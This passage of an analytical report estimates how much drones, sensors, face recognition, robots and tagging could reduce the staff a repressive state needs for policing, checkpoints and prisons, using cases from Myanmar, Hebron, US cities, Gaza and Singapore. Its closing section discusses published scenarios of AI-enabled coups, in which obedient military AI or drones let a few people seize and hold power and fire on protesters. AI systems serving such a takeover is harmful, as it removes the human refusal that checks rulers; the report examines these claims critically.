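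Holding the countryside is harder. The BBC report relayed by Alo says the army fully controlled less than half of Myanmar in mid-2026. Arnold finds drones less useful outside concentrated battles in and around towns, and leaves open whether they can pacify large rural areas. In the central lowlands, the campaign against village-based rebels tied down tens of thousands of soldiers, according to Britské listy's *Válka v Myanmaru směřuje v roce 2026 k bodu zlomu* (2026).

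Conscription itself requires control, because somebody has to check lists of residents, seize young men and stop them from running away. Khin Yi Yi Zaw (2026) reports in *An army of unwilling soldiers* that soldiers and militiamen were guarding 22 detained men at a school in the town of Ye-U in November 2026, but ten of the detainees escaped. An army that fills its ranks this way has to use some of its people to guard the others, and a drone over the school would have helped little.

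### Drones over crowds

Police and soldiers have used drones against protesters in two main ways, to film them and to drop tear gas.

Myanmar's army used drones extensively for surveillance in 2021, while it was killing unarmed protesters, according to ACLED. Commanders could use the cameras to see where a crowd was gathering, but soldiers and police on the streets broke it up. More than 500 people died in the crackdown. The army emptied the streets, but many young people then left the cities and joined the armed rebels, and the army needed far more soldiers to fight the war that followed.

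In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians protesting near the Gaza border fence. Police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same in February 2024 to farmers marching on Delhi, some of whom flew kites to bring the drones down. Both forces were trying to keep people from crossing a line, which is denial, and both also relied heavily on defenses on the ground. Soldiers with rifles stood along the Gaza fence, and the Haryana police had blocked the highway with concrete barriers and large numbers of officers behind them.

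Drones can therefore keep some officers out of reach of stones, and perhaps replace the officers who fire tear gas. But officers still have to hold the barrier, arrest the organisers and stop the crowd from coming back the next day. Tear gas is also useless against people who protest by staying at home. Train drivers can stop the railways by striking, without gathering in a square, and drones cannot make them go to work.

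### When denial might be enough

All of this assumes that the ruler wants something from the population. A ruler who is willing to kill, starve or expel people may not need to control them. He could hold a palace, a port and an oilfield, attack anyone who comes near, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. That would take far fewer people than any force density in the earlier sections implies, and it is probably the most plausible route to a very small security force.

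Myanmar's junta has gone some way in this direction. It has kept much of the country's oil and gas revenue, which doesn't depend on the goodwill of villagers. Arnold reports that more than 100,000 homes have been destroyed and over 3.5 million people displaced since the coup, and describes raiding and burning villages as a deliberate army tactic. The army has also blockaded trade and bombed schools, hospitals and camps for displaced people. ACLED doubts that air superiority will decide who holds the ground, but finds that it makes lasting administrations harder for rebels to run. A ruler can thus use air power to stop opponents from governing areas beyond his control.

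Even this campaign has used a great many people, because infantry carried out the raids. An air force could burn villages without infantry, but it can't control where the people it drives out go, and rebels pushed out of towns in Myanmar regrouped in the countryside. Oil and gas also need protection on the ground. Rebels took over some of the pumping stations on the pipelines to China, and the gas still flows only because they allow it.

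The ruler also loses what the people would have produced. A rough calculation shows when this matters:

yearly cost of control per inhabitant = force density ÷ 1,000 × yearly cost of one member of the force

With 10 security force members per 1,000 inhabitants, each costing $6,000 a year (both figures are invented), control costs $60 per inhabitant a year. If the average inhabitant brings the ruler more than that in taxes and useful work, emptying the area loses him money. In a rebellious region that needs 40 per 1,000, control costs $240 per inhabitant, and poor farmers there may well bring in less. Denial is therefore a realistic danger for poor border regions and for groups a ruler wants to be rid of, but it makes much less sense for the cities that pay for the government.

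Myanmar has suffered some of these losses. Its economy was still shrinking in early 2026 and inflation was expected to stay above 30 percent, according to Mathieson, though the fighting and sanctions would have done damage under any strategy. The Straits Times' *Myanmar says it is battling graft in military draft process* reports that tens of thousands of young people left the country after conscription began. Their departure deprived the army of potential soldiers and the economy of workers. If machines could do this work too, as Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues imagine, the ruler would lose less by driving people away, and this protection would weaken.

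Information is harder to replace. A drone camera can show a man carrying a rifle, but somebody usually has to tell the crew which house he sleeps in and whether he is the right man. Residents of Simon Pelé who might tell the police that have to live among the gang afterwards, and a force that is only overhead can't protect them. Every mistaken strike gives them another reason to say nothing. The government then knows less about whom to attack and is likely to kill more of the wrong people.

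## Judging checkpoints, searches and arrests

Haiti's drones can kill gang members, but searching someone still requires a person within arm's reach, as do most checkpoint work and nearly all arrests. A full encounter has six stages: stopping a person, establishing who they are, searching their body, bag or vehicle, deciding what to do, restraining them, and taking them away. Machines now do much of the identifying and part of the searching. At the other stages, they mainly help people who still have to be there.

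### Stopping people and finding out who they are

A locked turnstile stops people without any labour, as long as they can't walk around it, but stopping them in the street is harder. In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, 15 wheeled robots have worked at road junctions since May 2026. They detect cyclists without helmets and pedestrians who cross on red, and warn them aloud. By August they had issued more than 170,000 warnings, roughly 100 per robot per day, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The manufacturer says some offences fell by more than 40 percent, which Reuters could not verify. But the robots have no weapons and no power of arrest, so a cyclist can ignore the warning and ride on.

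Identification is much further advanced, for example at Israeli checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron. About 33,000 Palestinians and 850 Israeli settlers live in the part of the city under Israeli military rule. Soldiers used to phone an operator who looked people up in a database, and Palestinians often waited a very long time, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). A phone app called Blue Wolf now shows soldiers the same information immediately. At the checkpoints, a system called Red Wolf photographs people as they enter and compares their faces with its records.

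Amnesty's evidence comes from residents, its own visits and soldiers' testimonies collected by the veterans' group Breaking the Silence. The army responded only that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

A reservist who operated Red Wolf described the procedure in an interview published by the New Israel Fund, which finances Breaking the Silence. If the computer shows a green light, the soldier checks the person and presses a button to release the turnstile. If the light is yellow, the soldier phones headquarters for instructions. If it is red, the soldier closes the checkpoint and calls others to make the arrest. The reservist had never had a red light, because wanted people use gaps in the barrier elsewhere. In his experience, the system mainly shortened the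 check for people who would have passed anyway.

The system also gave soldiers more work, because they had to match faces to identity cards until the computer recognised the faces. The reservist's division held a competition to enter the most new names. Amnesty reports that the best-performing units photographed more than 1,000 Palestinians a week with Blue Wolf.

The checkpoints also remained staffed after the new equipment arrived. In 2019 the UN counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in this part of Hebron, six of them with turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition, according to Amnesty. If each of the 21 had only two soldiers on duty (an invented figure), the staffing factor of five would mean 210 soldiers in total. That is 6.4 per 1,000 Palestinian residents for checkpoints alone, slightly more than the rate for Russia's entire police and National Guard on the narrow count.

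Airports probably save more staff on identification. An electronic gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip, while one officer watches several gates and deals with the people they reject. Suppose 1,000 passengers arrive in an hour and an officer at a desk can check 60 of them. Without gates, the airport needs 17 officers on duty. If the gates accept 90 percent of passengers, two officers can check the rest and perhaps three can watch the gates. That makes five officers instead of 17, a reduction factor of 3.4.

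These figures are invented. Airports are also a favourable setting for automation, because passengers carry reliable documents, want to get through and cannot go around the gates. Having fewer staff is also a problem when the machines break down. When Britain's gates failed one evening in May 2024, long queues formed at airports across the country.

### Searching and deciding

X-ray portals can scan a lorry as it drives through, which saves a lot of unpacking. But somebody usually has to examine the image and, if it shows an odd shape behind a panel, open the panel. Airport body scanners similarly mark a spot on an outline of the passenger, and an officer pats down that part of the body.

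Customs officers at Shenzhen's airport use robots to scan the labels and check the cargo lists of fruit and seafood shipments. People's Daily Online's *Customs robots speed up fresh Asia-Pacific imports in Shenzhen, south China's Guangdong* (2026) says this reduces manual inspection time, but doesn't say by how much or whether customs needs fewer officers. The labels only show what the sender claims is in the box.

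Deciding whether to let someone through a checkpoint takes hardly any labour. In Hebron the database does most of this, and Amnesty warns that the system could also turn people away without human involvement. Automating the decision barely changes the number of soldiers needed, because the soldier who presses the button also checks people and guards the turnstile. It may have more effect on soldiers' ability to refuse orders. A soldier who felt sorry for a wanted man could once have pretended not to recognise him, but that is probably harder when a networked computer has already shown a red light.

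### Restraining people and taking them away

No police force or army is known to routinely use a robot to handcuff people and lead them away. The machines that come closest mostly keep people at a distance. In 2022 Israel installed remotely controlled turrets at two places in the West Bank. They use AI to track targets and can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, according to the Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. One stood over the checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. The army said it was testing the turret for crowd dispersal, without live fire, as VICE's *Israel deploys AI powered turret in the West Bank* reports. Such a turret can drive a crowd back from a checkpoint, but soldiers still have to go in to arrest anyone in it.

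An arrest usually takes several people at once, because they have to surround the suspect, hold the suspect's arms, watch bystanders and drive the suspect to a police station. Six officers came to arrest Porcha Woodruff in Detroit. Officers can use software to find out where to go and a drone to follow a suspect who runs, but neither reduces the number of people needed to make the arrest.

### Why handling people is harder than handling boxes

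Industrial robots are good at repeating a movement on objects that are always the same shape. People have different bodies and wear anything from a T-shirt to three coats. A robot that searches them has to feel the difference between a phone, a knife and a hip bone through cloth. People may also try to deceive it, for example by passing a pistol to a child before they reach the front of the queue.

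Homes are just as difficult to search, because a team has to get past locked doors, stairs and dogs, go through full cupboards, and notice what looks wrong, such as fresh plaster on one wall.

Resistance makes all of this worse. If a robot grips a struggling man too loosely, he gets away, and if it grips too tightly, it can break his arm. A security force that wants to question him needs him alive, so it can't just use more force. Mistakes are also more serious than in a warehouse. A robot that drops one box in a hundred may still be useful, but at a checkpoint that searches 1,000 people a day, a robot that injures one person in a hundred would injure ten people a day.

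Robots have quickly become better at handling objects. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had not been trained in. But in January 2026 the Chinese manufacturer UBTech said that its latest humanoid robot, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. The real figure is probably no higher, since UBTech has little reason to understate its own robot's performance.

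A robot that works at half the speed of a human could still save a lot of labour. Keeping one post filled day and night takes five people, and two such robots working around the clock would do as much, although somebody would have to repair and supervise them. Robots might therefore replace some of the people who unload lorries for inspection well before they can search the driver. A robot this slow would be useless for arrests, because the suspect could outrun it.

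A trial in which robots searched clothed volunteers who hid objects and struggled would provide stronger evidence, if it published the numbers of missed objects and injuries. Until such results exist, the reduction factor for searching people and making arrests should stay at one.

### Robots on Chinese streets and at the border

China has put more police robots in public view than other countries, but many are closer to demonstrations than to routine work. In June 2025, Chengdu sent out a team of wheeled and legged robots to patrol alongside human officers, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026). In September 2026, a robot police station opened in Bantian with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol cars. The authorities say the robots are meant to assist officers rather than replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots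 Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols*. One model that patrols there is 1.38 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms, so most adults could push it over.

At China's border with Vietnam, Walker S2 robots guide queues and read container codes, while officers check the results. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?*, puts the project's value at almost $40 million. This appears to be UBTech's 264 million yuan contract in the border city of Fangchenggang. But KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* says that contract covers a centre for testing humanoid robots and collecting data, as well as an AI education project, so the price is a poor guide to how much border work the robots do.

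Hangzhou's traffic robots come closest to doing routine work. They operate from 7 am to 6 pm without remote control, and nearly 50 such robots now work in about eight cities. Even so, People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a police officer directing rush-hour traffic on the other side of the junction from a robot.

The manufacturer expects almost 200 of these robots by the end of the year. If each one fully replaced an officer for 11 hours every day, it would save about 4,000 hours a year, or the work of 2.3 officers. Two hundred robots would then replace about 460 officers, less than 0.02 percent of China's roughly 2.6 million police.

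### Calls that a drone can close

Police in a growing number of American cities send a drone to emergency calls ahead of the officers. A pilot listens to the call, flies the drone to the address and looks at what is happening. Sometimes the pilot finds that the cars in a reported crash have driven off or that nobody is there, and the officers don't have to go.

The best evidence is from a randomised trial of police drones that the criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer, ran in Montgomery County, Maryland. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* gives the early results. The drones reached the scene in a median of 4.6 minutes, compared with 12.3 for patrol officers. In 19.5 percent of deployments, the pilots decided that no officer needed to go.

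Other figures come from the police themselves. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026), in California, has the longest record. The figures for Los Angeles are in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *LAPD drone program assisting in pursuits, locating missing persons*, and those for Fresno are in Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*. Cincinnati's were presented at a session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*. The National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026) reports the highest share, from Schenectady, New York, which it says set up its programme specifically to close calls. Nearly the same text appears on the drone vendor's website.

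| Place | Drone flights | Closed without an officer on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County | 652 | 19.5 percent |
| Chula Vista, since 2018 | 25,000 | 18.5 percent |
| Cincinnati | not given | 21 percent |
| Fresno | 275 | about 20 percent |
| Los Angeles, first year | 9,800 | 9 percent |
| Schenectady | about 1,500 | 33 percent |

If a drone closes a fifth of the calls it flies to, officers make 80 trips instead of 100, a reduction factor of 1.25 before counting the pilots. In Los Angeles, this saves few hours. About 9 percent of the 9,800 drone flights in a year led to a cancelled police response, or about 880 cancellations. Most police agencies send at least two officers to urgent calls, according to Western City. If each cancelled response would have taken two officers an hour, the drones saved about 1,760 hours, the yearly work of one officer in a force of more than 8,000.

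Chula Vista's drones closed about 620 calls a year, which saved 1,240 hours on the same assumptions. Staffing one pilot's post for twelve hours a day takes 4,380 hours a year. The programme therefore uses more labour than it saves if cancelled trips are the only saving counted.

That judgement is somewhat unfair, because drones also save time on calls that officers do attend. Mourtgos found that response times improved even for calls without a drone, which suggests that patrol officers had more time. The police chief of Orlando, Florida, says that a drone can show whether a report of gunfire needs officers from across the city. Drones can probably save the most work on lower-priority calls. San Francisco tested them on such calls from May to August 2026, in a trial that Coles (2026) registered in *Trial Phoenix*.

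But police departments also find new work for the drones. Cincinnati moved officers off patrol to fly them and later doubled the size of its drone unit. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, reported thefts and arrests both rose at first, because shops began to call the police more often. Chula Vista's drones have played a part in 4,138 arrests, but officers still had to make every one, because a drone "cannot make an arrest", as a defence lawyer points out in Fernández's *Called 911?*.

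### Few guards behind many sensors

Israel's barrier around Gaza, finished in December 2021 at a cost of more than $1 billion, was a far more ambitious attempt to replace guards with sensors. It ran for about 65 kilometres and combined a six-metre fence with an underground wall, radar, cameras and remotely operated machine guns. Young conscripts, most of them women, watched the screens at nearby bases. Keeping two guards every 200 metres around the clock would have taken about 3,250 people, so the sensors could save a great deal of labour on a quiet day.

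Hamas began its attack on 7 October 2023 by using small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications towers and remote-controlled guns, while rockets kept soldiers in their shelters. Fighters then opened dozens of gaps in the fence with explosives and bulldozers. At the Nahal Oz base, which housed many of the soldiers who watched the screens, the attackers killed 53 soldiers and took ten hostage.

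The army's own investigation, published in February 2025, concluded that more than 5,000 people had crossed from Gaza that day, heavily outnumbering the several hundred soldiers on the border, and that the division responsible for the area had lost control of it for hours. It found that the army had relied too much on the barrier and had not prepared for an attack on this scale. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found in its own inquiry that it too had overestimated the barrier.

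Both inquiries also blamed failures of intelligence. The army could have brought in more troops if it had been warned, but even 3,250 guards standing in pairs might not have stopped a surprise attack by thousands of people. Few security forces will ever face such an assault, and sensors may be adequate against smugglers or a few infiltrators.

A sensor replaces the guard who notices an intruder, but enough people to stop the intruder still have to be close by. Cameras that depend on the same towers can also all fail within minutes. Keeping 1,000 soldiers on call near the fence, with one relief for each, would have taken 2,000 people, more than half the number the army saved by not posting guards.

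### A checkpoint with six posts

Suppose a road checkpoint has six posts, filled day and night. One person stops vehicles, one checks documents, one searches vehicles, one searches people and their bags, and two provide armed cover. Each post takes five people to keep filled, so the checkpoint employs about 30. If cameras and a database take over the document checks and a drive-through scanner replaces the vehicle searcher, the checkpoint needs only four posts, or about 20 people.

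That gives a reduction factor of 1.5, provided that software can interpret the scans. If a person has to do it, the result depends on how many checkpoints that person can serve:

| Arrangement | Posts per checkpoint | People | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 6 | 30 | 1 |
| Identification and vehicle scanning automated | 4 | 20 | 1.5 |
| The same, with one image analyst for four checkpoints | 4.25 | 21 | 1.4 |
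| The same, with one image analyst for each checkpoint | 5 | 25 | 1.2 |
| One analyst for four checkpoints, and an automatic road barrier | 3.25 | 16 | 1.8 |

Somebody also has to open the vehicles that the scanner flags. If 500 vehicles pass in a day and the scanner flags 5 percent of them, 25 need to be searched. At 20 minutes each, the searches add more than eight hours of work. The person who searches people and bags can also search these vehicles only if that job leaves them free for about a third of the day.

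Arrests are also difficult, because if two of the four people on duty take a suspect away, the other two can hardly keep the road open. The Hebron procedure avoids this by closing the checkpoint and calling others. If arrests are rare, one arrest team can serve many checkpoints. This reduces the number of people needed, but a force could share a team this way without any machines.

The ten people who leave the payroll checked papers and looked into car boots. The 20 who stay include everyone who searches people or points a gun at them, and these are the jobs where a refusal would matter most.

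## Judging detention

An arrest may take six officers a few hours, but the prisoner then needs guarding for every hour of the sentence. Prisons also look like a good place to use machines, because the doors lock, the staff know who lives there and cameras can go almost anywhere.

### Why prisons need permanent posts

Officers count the prisoners several times a day. They unlock cells, hand out meals and medicines, and take people to exercise, work, visits, court and the doctor. They search cells and prisoners for phones, drugs and weapons. When a fight breaks out, several officers have to get there quickly, pull people apart and take the injured to a nurse. Most of this stops at night, but somebody still has to respond to a fire or a suicide attempt.

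The gate, the control room, the housing units and the emergency team must be staffed around the clock, and each post takes about five people to fill. Hospital stays require especially many staff. If two officers guard one patient around the clock, the job takes about ten people.

A prison can reduce its guards' work by letting prisoners do less. Singapore's home affairs minister told parliament that prisoners typically get at least an hour of recreation outside their cells on weekdays (Shanmugam 2022, *Prison Conditions and Rehabilitation*). He said staff numbers were a consideration because these activities are riskier and need closer supervision. A prison with few staff can therefore end up keeping prisoners locked in for most of the day.

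### Staffing from Norway to El Salvador

European prisons had a median of 1.4 prisoners per staff member in January 2025, according to *Prisons and Prisoners in Europe 2025* (Aebi and Cocco 2026), a summary of the Council of Europe's annual survey. Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had 0.8, and Türkiye had 4.6. These counts can include teachers, nurses and clerks, and countries define staff differently. The median was 3.2 prisoners per officer working mainly on security. If prisons employ five such officers for each one on duty, that is about 16 prisoners per security officer on duty.

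Singapore has run its prisons with fewer staff per prisoner. It had 7.5 prisoners per staff member in 2006 and 5.9 in 2015, according to the Singapore Prison Service's *Inmate to Prison Staff Ratio* (2016). These figures exclude headquarters staff.

El Salvador has gone furthest in locking people up. It has arrested suspected gang members en masse since March 2022, and two years later its prisons held about 109,500 people, or roughly 1.7 percent of the population, based on World Prison Brief's capacity and occupancy figures. Its best-known prison, CECOT, held 14,532 people in June 2024, according to El Salvador Now's *CECOT is the only prison not overcrowded in El Salvador* (2024). El Salvador Info reports that, according to the government, 1,000 guards, 600 soldiers and 250 police officers secure the prison.

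If these 1,850 people are the whole staff, CECOT had 7.9 prisoners per staff member. But if 1,850 are on duty at any moment, the total staff would be about 9,250 and the ratio only 1.6, close to the European median. No independent count shows which reading is right.

The table applies these ratios to 10,000 prisoners, slightly fewer than a country of ten million people would have at the median European rate of imprisonment.

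| System | Who is counted | Prisoners per person counted | People for 10,000 prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, 2025 | all staff | 0.8 | 12,500 |
| European median, 2025 | all staff | 1.4 | 7,100 |
| Hong Kong, 2025 | all posts, filled or vacant | 1.4 | 7,000 |
| European median, 2025 | security officers only | 3.2 | 3,100 |
| Türkiye, 2025 | all staff | 4.6 | 2,200 |
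| Singapore, 2015 | staff working in prisons | 5.9 | 1,700 |
| CECOT, 2024 | guards, soldiers and police, on the first reading | 7.9 | 1,300 |

Even without CECOT, the highest figure for all staff is more than seven times the lowest. Most of this difference probably comes from what the prisons provide and how much risk they accept, since Türkiye is not known for having automated its prisons and had 131 prisoners for every 100 places.

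CECOT does without much of the ordinary work of a prison. PBS reports that each cell holds 65 to 70 people, and that prisoners get no visits, workshops or education and never go outside. Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran rights group Cristosal interviewed Venezuelans who had been held there, and all of them described serious abuse that happened almost every day. The two groups concluded that the beatings were systematic and seemed designed to subjugate the prisoners. A ruler who accepts such conditions can probably run prisons with few staff, but still needs guards who are willing to beat prisoners.

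### What smart prisons have saved

Singapore began a programme called "Prisons Without Guards" in 2017. Justice Trends' *Technology Implementation Case*, written by a Singaporean prison official, describes software that looks for fights and self-harm in camera footage and alerts officers, who then check whether the alert is correct. Medical consultations by video save officers the work of escorting prisoners to hospital. The article gives no figures for the staff saved.

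Automating some prison tasks, such as counting prisoners, saves little staff time. Officers in Changi Prison usually counted prisoners three times a day, taking up to half an hour each time, according to Mothership's *Changi Prison has new tech able to detect fights in cells* (2018). If face recognition did all the counting, it would save each counting officer at most 1.5 hours a day, or about 550 hours a year, which is a third of one employee's working time. The prison could cut a post only if that officer wasn't needed on the unit for anything else. The prison also gave inmates wristbands that record attendance and pay for small purchases, so officers no longer had to write down orders.

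Singapore had low prison staffing before this programme. The ratio fell from 7.5 to 6 prisoners per staff member between 2011 and 2013, when the number of staff grew by 27 percent, according to the service's *Number of staff employed in adult prisons, penal institutions or correctional institutions* (2016). More recent figures are not fully comparable. Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Head P Ministry of Home Affairs* (2025) lists 1,954 uniformed prison staff for the 2025 financial year, and the prisons held 8,886 people at the end of 2025. That is 4.5 prisoners per uniformed officer, counting officers who work outside the prisons but not civilian staff. These figures give no evidence that each officer now looks after more prisoners than before.

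According to GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards*, the prisons commissioner who promoted the idea called it a deliberately provocative vision. He said he had no plan to cut staff, who would spend more time on rehabilitation.

Cameras now cover all inmate areas in Singapore's prisons, but assaults rose from 54.4 per 10,000 prisoners in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025, as *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025* reports. The prison service blames an increase in young and remand prisoners. Only two prisons had tried the software that detects aggression. The rate is still low by international standards, so the rise is weak evidence against the technology. Better cameras may also detect assaults that officers used to miss.

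In September 2026 the Singapore Prison Service (2026) presented a patrol robot that can drive itself along fixed routes, transmit video and, on an officer's command, use a loud acoustic device or irritant spray. The robot, which is still being trialled, would let officers stay out of a fight for longer. Officers in a control room still make every decision about force and are responsible for any follow-up, and people still have to go in to handcuff or treat the prisoners.

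In 2019 Hong Kong's prison officials were testing robots, wristbands and video analysis, partly to relieve overworked staff who kept resigning, according to the South China Morning Post's *Robot warders check on inmates as Hong Kong tests ‘smart prison’ devices*. The first smart prison held only 160 people, about 2 percent of the city's prisoners, according to an opinion piece in the same newspaper.

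Across Hong Kong's prison system, the average number of prisoners rose by 35 percent between 2022 and 2025, from 7,614 to 10,315, according to Correctional Services Department statistics. The department has 7,193 posts, and the government has not let the civil service as a whole grow since 2021. If the department's posts stayed about level, the number of prisoners per post rose by roughly a third. That rise does not by itself show a gain from automation, because a hiring freeze would produce the same figures. The department (2026) also says that the rising number of prisoners has overcrowded its reception centres and led to more indiscipline.

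Hong Kong plans to cut another 179 prison posts in 2026–27, about 2.5 percent of the total. The prison department attributes this partly to a 2 percent cut across the civil service and partly to expiring posts and redeployment. The cut may rely on technology, but it doesn't measure how many posts technology saved.

Mainland China has built smart prisons too. Press reports in 2019 described cameras and sensors in every cell at Yancheng, a prison near Beijing, with software that would write a daily report on each prisoner. There seems to be no public count of the guards there before and after the change.

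Electronic doors are an older and more convincing example. One officer in a control room can open doors on several units, replacing officers who would otherwise stand there with keys. How many officers this replaces depends on the building's layout, and the prison still needs officers close enough to deal with whoever walks through the doors.

### Prisoners and gangs as guards

Texas once ran its prisons with about twelve prisoners per officer, far more than in Türkiye or Singapore. It could do this because prisoners known as building tenders kept order in the cell blocks. Staff chose them, often for their strength and willingness to use violence, and rewarded them with privileges. The tenders informed on other prisoners, settled disputes and beat people who disobeyed.

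A federal judge condemned the building tender system in *Ruiz v. Estelle* in 1980. Texas agreed in 1982 to dismantle it, and then had to hire many more officers. Gangs grew in the meantime, and prisoners killed 52 fellow prisoners in 1984 and 1985. Other changes unsettled the prisons in those years, but the building tenders had evidently been doing much of the guards' work.

Arkansas went further by giving prisoners guns. A federal court found that the state's Cummins prison farm had about 35 paid employees for just under 1,000 prisoners. At that ratio, 10,000 prisoners would require only about 350 employees, but the state would also rely on hundreds of armed prisoners.

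In some Latin American prisons, guards control the outer wall and leave order inside to gangs or elected prisoners. At San Pedro in La Paz, Bolivia, prisoners have long managed daily life and bought and sold cells. Such prisons can be fairly peaceful while one group is firmly in charge and profits from keeping order.

A gang that controls prisons also gains power over the state. In 2006 the Brazilian gang PCC coordinated revolts in more than 70 prisons while its members attacked police outside. In 2023 Venezuela sent about 11,000 soldiers and police to retake Tocorón prison from the gang Tren de Aragua. The prison reportedly held only about 1,600 people, so the state sent almost seven people per prisoner to regain control of a prison that had employed few staff because the state had given up control of the inside.

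Building tenders and gangs reduce the number of paid guards but not the number of people guarding. For a ruler worried that guards will refuse orders, they may be worse than employees, since he cannot easily dismiss them.

### Tags instead of cells

Electronic tagging can save far more labour than cameras in a prison, because tagged people feed, house and look after themselves. The US immigration agency ICE had roughly 180,000 people in its main monitoring programme in mid-2025. Most checked in with a phone app, and others wore ankle or wrist trackers. Former employees of the contractor, BI, have described caseloads of 300 or more people per case manager.

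If each case manager handles 300 people, supervising 10,000 takes about 33 case managers. Even if technicians, alarm operators and administrators raised the total to 200, it would be a small fraction of the 7,100 staff that a prison system holding 10,000 people would have at the European median. But case managers with caseloads that large can do little more than deal with missed check-ins and appointments.

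BI's staff cannot arrest anyone, so when a person cuts off a tracker or stops answering, the staff report it to ICE, whose officers decide whether to search. If 5 percent of 10,000 people disappeared each year and finding each one took 100 hours of police work (both figures are invented), the searches would occupy about 29 officers. If half disappeared, the searches would occupy nearly 290, still far fewer than prisons need.

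The larger demand for staff comes from people who have to go back to a cell. In Singapore, 96.3 percent of ordinary prisoners completed their community programmes in 2025, compared with 64.5 percent of people from drug rehabilitation centres, according to the Singapore Prison Service. These programmes can include electronic monitoring, but people can fail them for unrelated reasons, such as failing a urine test. If a third of 10,000 tagged people went back to prison, guarding them at the European median ratio of staff to prisoners would take about 2,400 staff.

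Tagging therefore works best on people who would mostly have stayed put anyway, and poorly on determined opponents who have friends to hide them. A tag can show that a strike leader is at home, but he can still organise the strike from there. Tagging also requires prisons, because it is enforced by the threat of imprisonment.

Governments may also use tags to supervise more people without closing prison cells. The Council of Europe's *Alternative sanctions to imprisonment grow moderately in Europe* reports that the number of people on probation rose by 2.7 percent in the year to January 2025, while almost half of Europe's prison systems were overcrowded or nearly full. Probation includes much more than tagging, but its growth had evidently not emptied the prisons.

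### When too few guards turn up

Prisons that run short of staff usually lock people in their cells first, because escorts and recreation take the most supervision. Searches and regular checks suffer next. An inquiry into a 2016 riot involving more than 500 prisoners at Birmingham prison in England found that chronic staff shortages had left prisoners largely policing themselves.

Cameras in a jail help little when nobody is watching them, and leaving a single post unattended can create far more work than it saves. Ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail on 16 May 2025 through a hole behind a toilet. The civilian employee monitoring their unit had gone to get food, and staff noticed the escape only at a headcount more than seven hours later. The sheriff blamed faulty locks and a shortage of staff, though the men may also have had inside help. More than 200 officers joined the search, and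 it took almost five months to catch the last man.

Guards can also stay away on purpose. In February 2025 officers walked out of nearly all of New York's 42 state prisons over forced overtime and dangerous conditions. The state suspended visits, kept prisoners locked in and sent thousands of National Guard soldiers to replace the strikers. After three weeks it dismissed about 2,000 officers who refused to return, and it still needed soldiers in the prisons months later. The strike severely disrupted the prisons, but the prisoners stayed in custody because the state had another force willing to guard them.

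### Automating ten prisons

A hypothetical prison for 1,000 people illustrates how many officers machines might save. Its 40 permanent posts need five officers each, or 200 in total. That is five prisoners per officer, which is between the ratios in Türkiye and Singapore.

| Work | Permanent posts before | Permanent posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Control room and gate | 6 | 5 |
| Perimeter | 4 | 1 |
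| Housing units | 20 | 14 |
| Searches and escorts | 6 | 5 |
| Response to violence | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 29 |

The 29 posts need 145 officers. Ten technicians to maintain the cameras, doors and robots bring the total to 155, a reduction factor of 1.3. Ten such prisons could hold 10,000 people with 1,550 staff instead of 2,000, not counting cooks, nurses and administrators. The factor is a guess, but none of the published staffing figures from Singapore or Hong Kong supports a higher one.

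Mass arrests could easily outweigh this saving. If a country of ten million imprisoned the same share of its people as El Salvador, it would have about 170,000 prisoners. Guarding them would take 34,000 officers, or about 26,000 with the machines. Those 26,000 would come on top of the 75,000 to 120,000 full-time staff that a repressive state of this size might already employ.

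## Adding up the smallest staff that could hold a country

Detention was the last task, so this section adds up the staff for every task to estimate how small a whole security force could become. The writers who expect very small forces have not published such an estimate. They mostly describe machines that could replace everyone and discuss who would command them.

### What the published claims assume

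Forethought's scenario in which one person rules assumes robots that fully replace soldiers, and AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. Forethought points out that an AI system could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as a person, so one machine could fill a round-the-clock post that now takes five people.

Forethought gives headcounts only for seizing power. It lists coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon and 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in the 1960s, and by 10 in Ghana in 1981. These numbers are a poor guide to how many people it takes to hold a country. In Gabon, French troops put the president back in office within days.

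Tom Davidson, the report's first author, has since developed the argument in interviews. According to the notes to his appearance on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones could be enough to seize power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he says that secret control of about 10 percent of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis. The first figure counts machines rather than staff, and both figures are about the takeover itself.

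Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if only the military were automated, a coup in a country like the United States would still bring everything to a halt, because people would not accept the new government. He sees two ways around this. Machines that follow instructions would fire on protesters when human soldiers might refuse, and robots could do the jobs of people on strike. He also imagines a million drones following people to make sure they work.

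In a country of ten million, a million drones would be one for every ten inhabitants. If one operator could run 100 drones, which RUSI says is now possible, the drones would need 10,000 operators on duty, or 50,000 in total. The idea therefore saves staff only if the drones hardly ever need an operator, as Davidson assumes.

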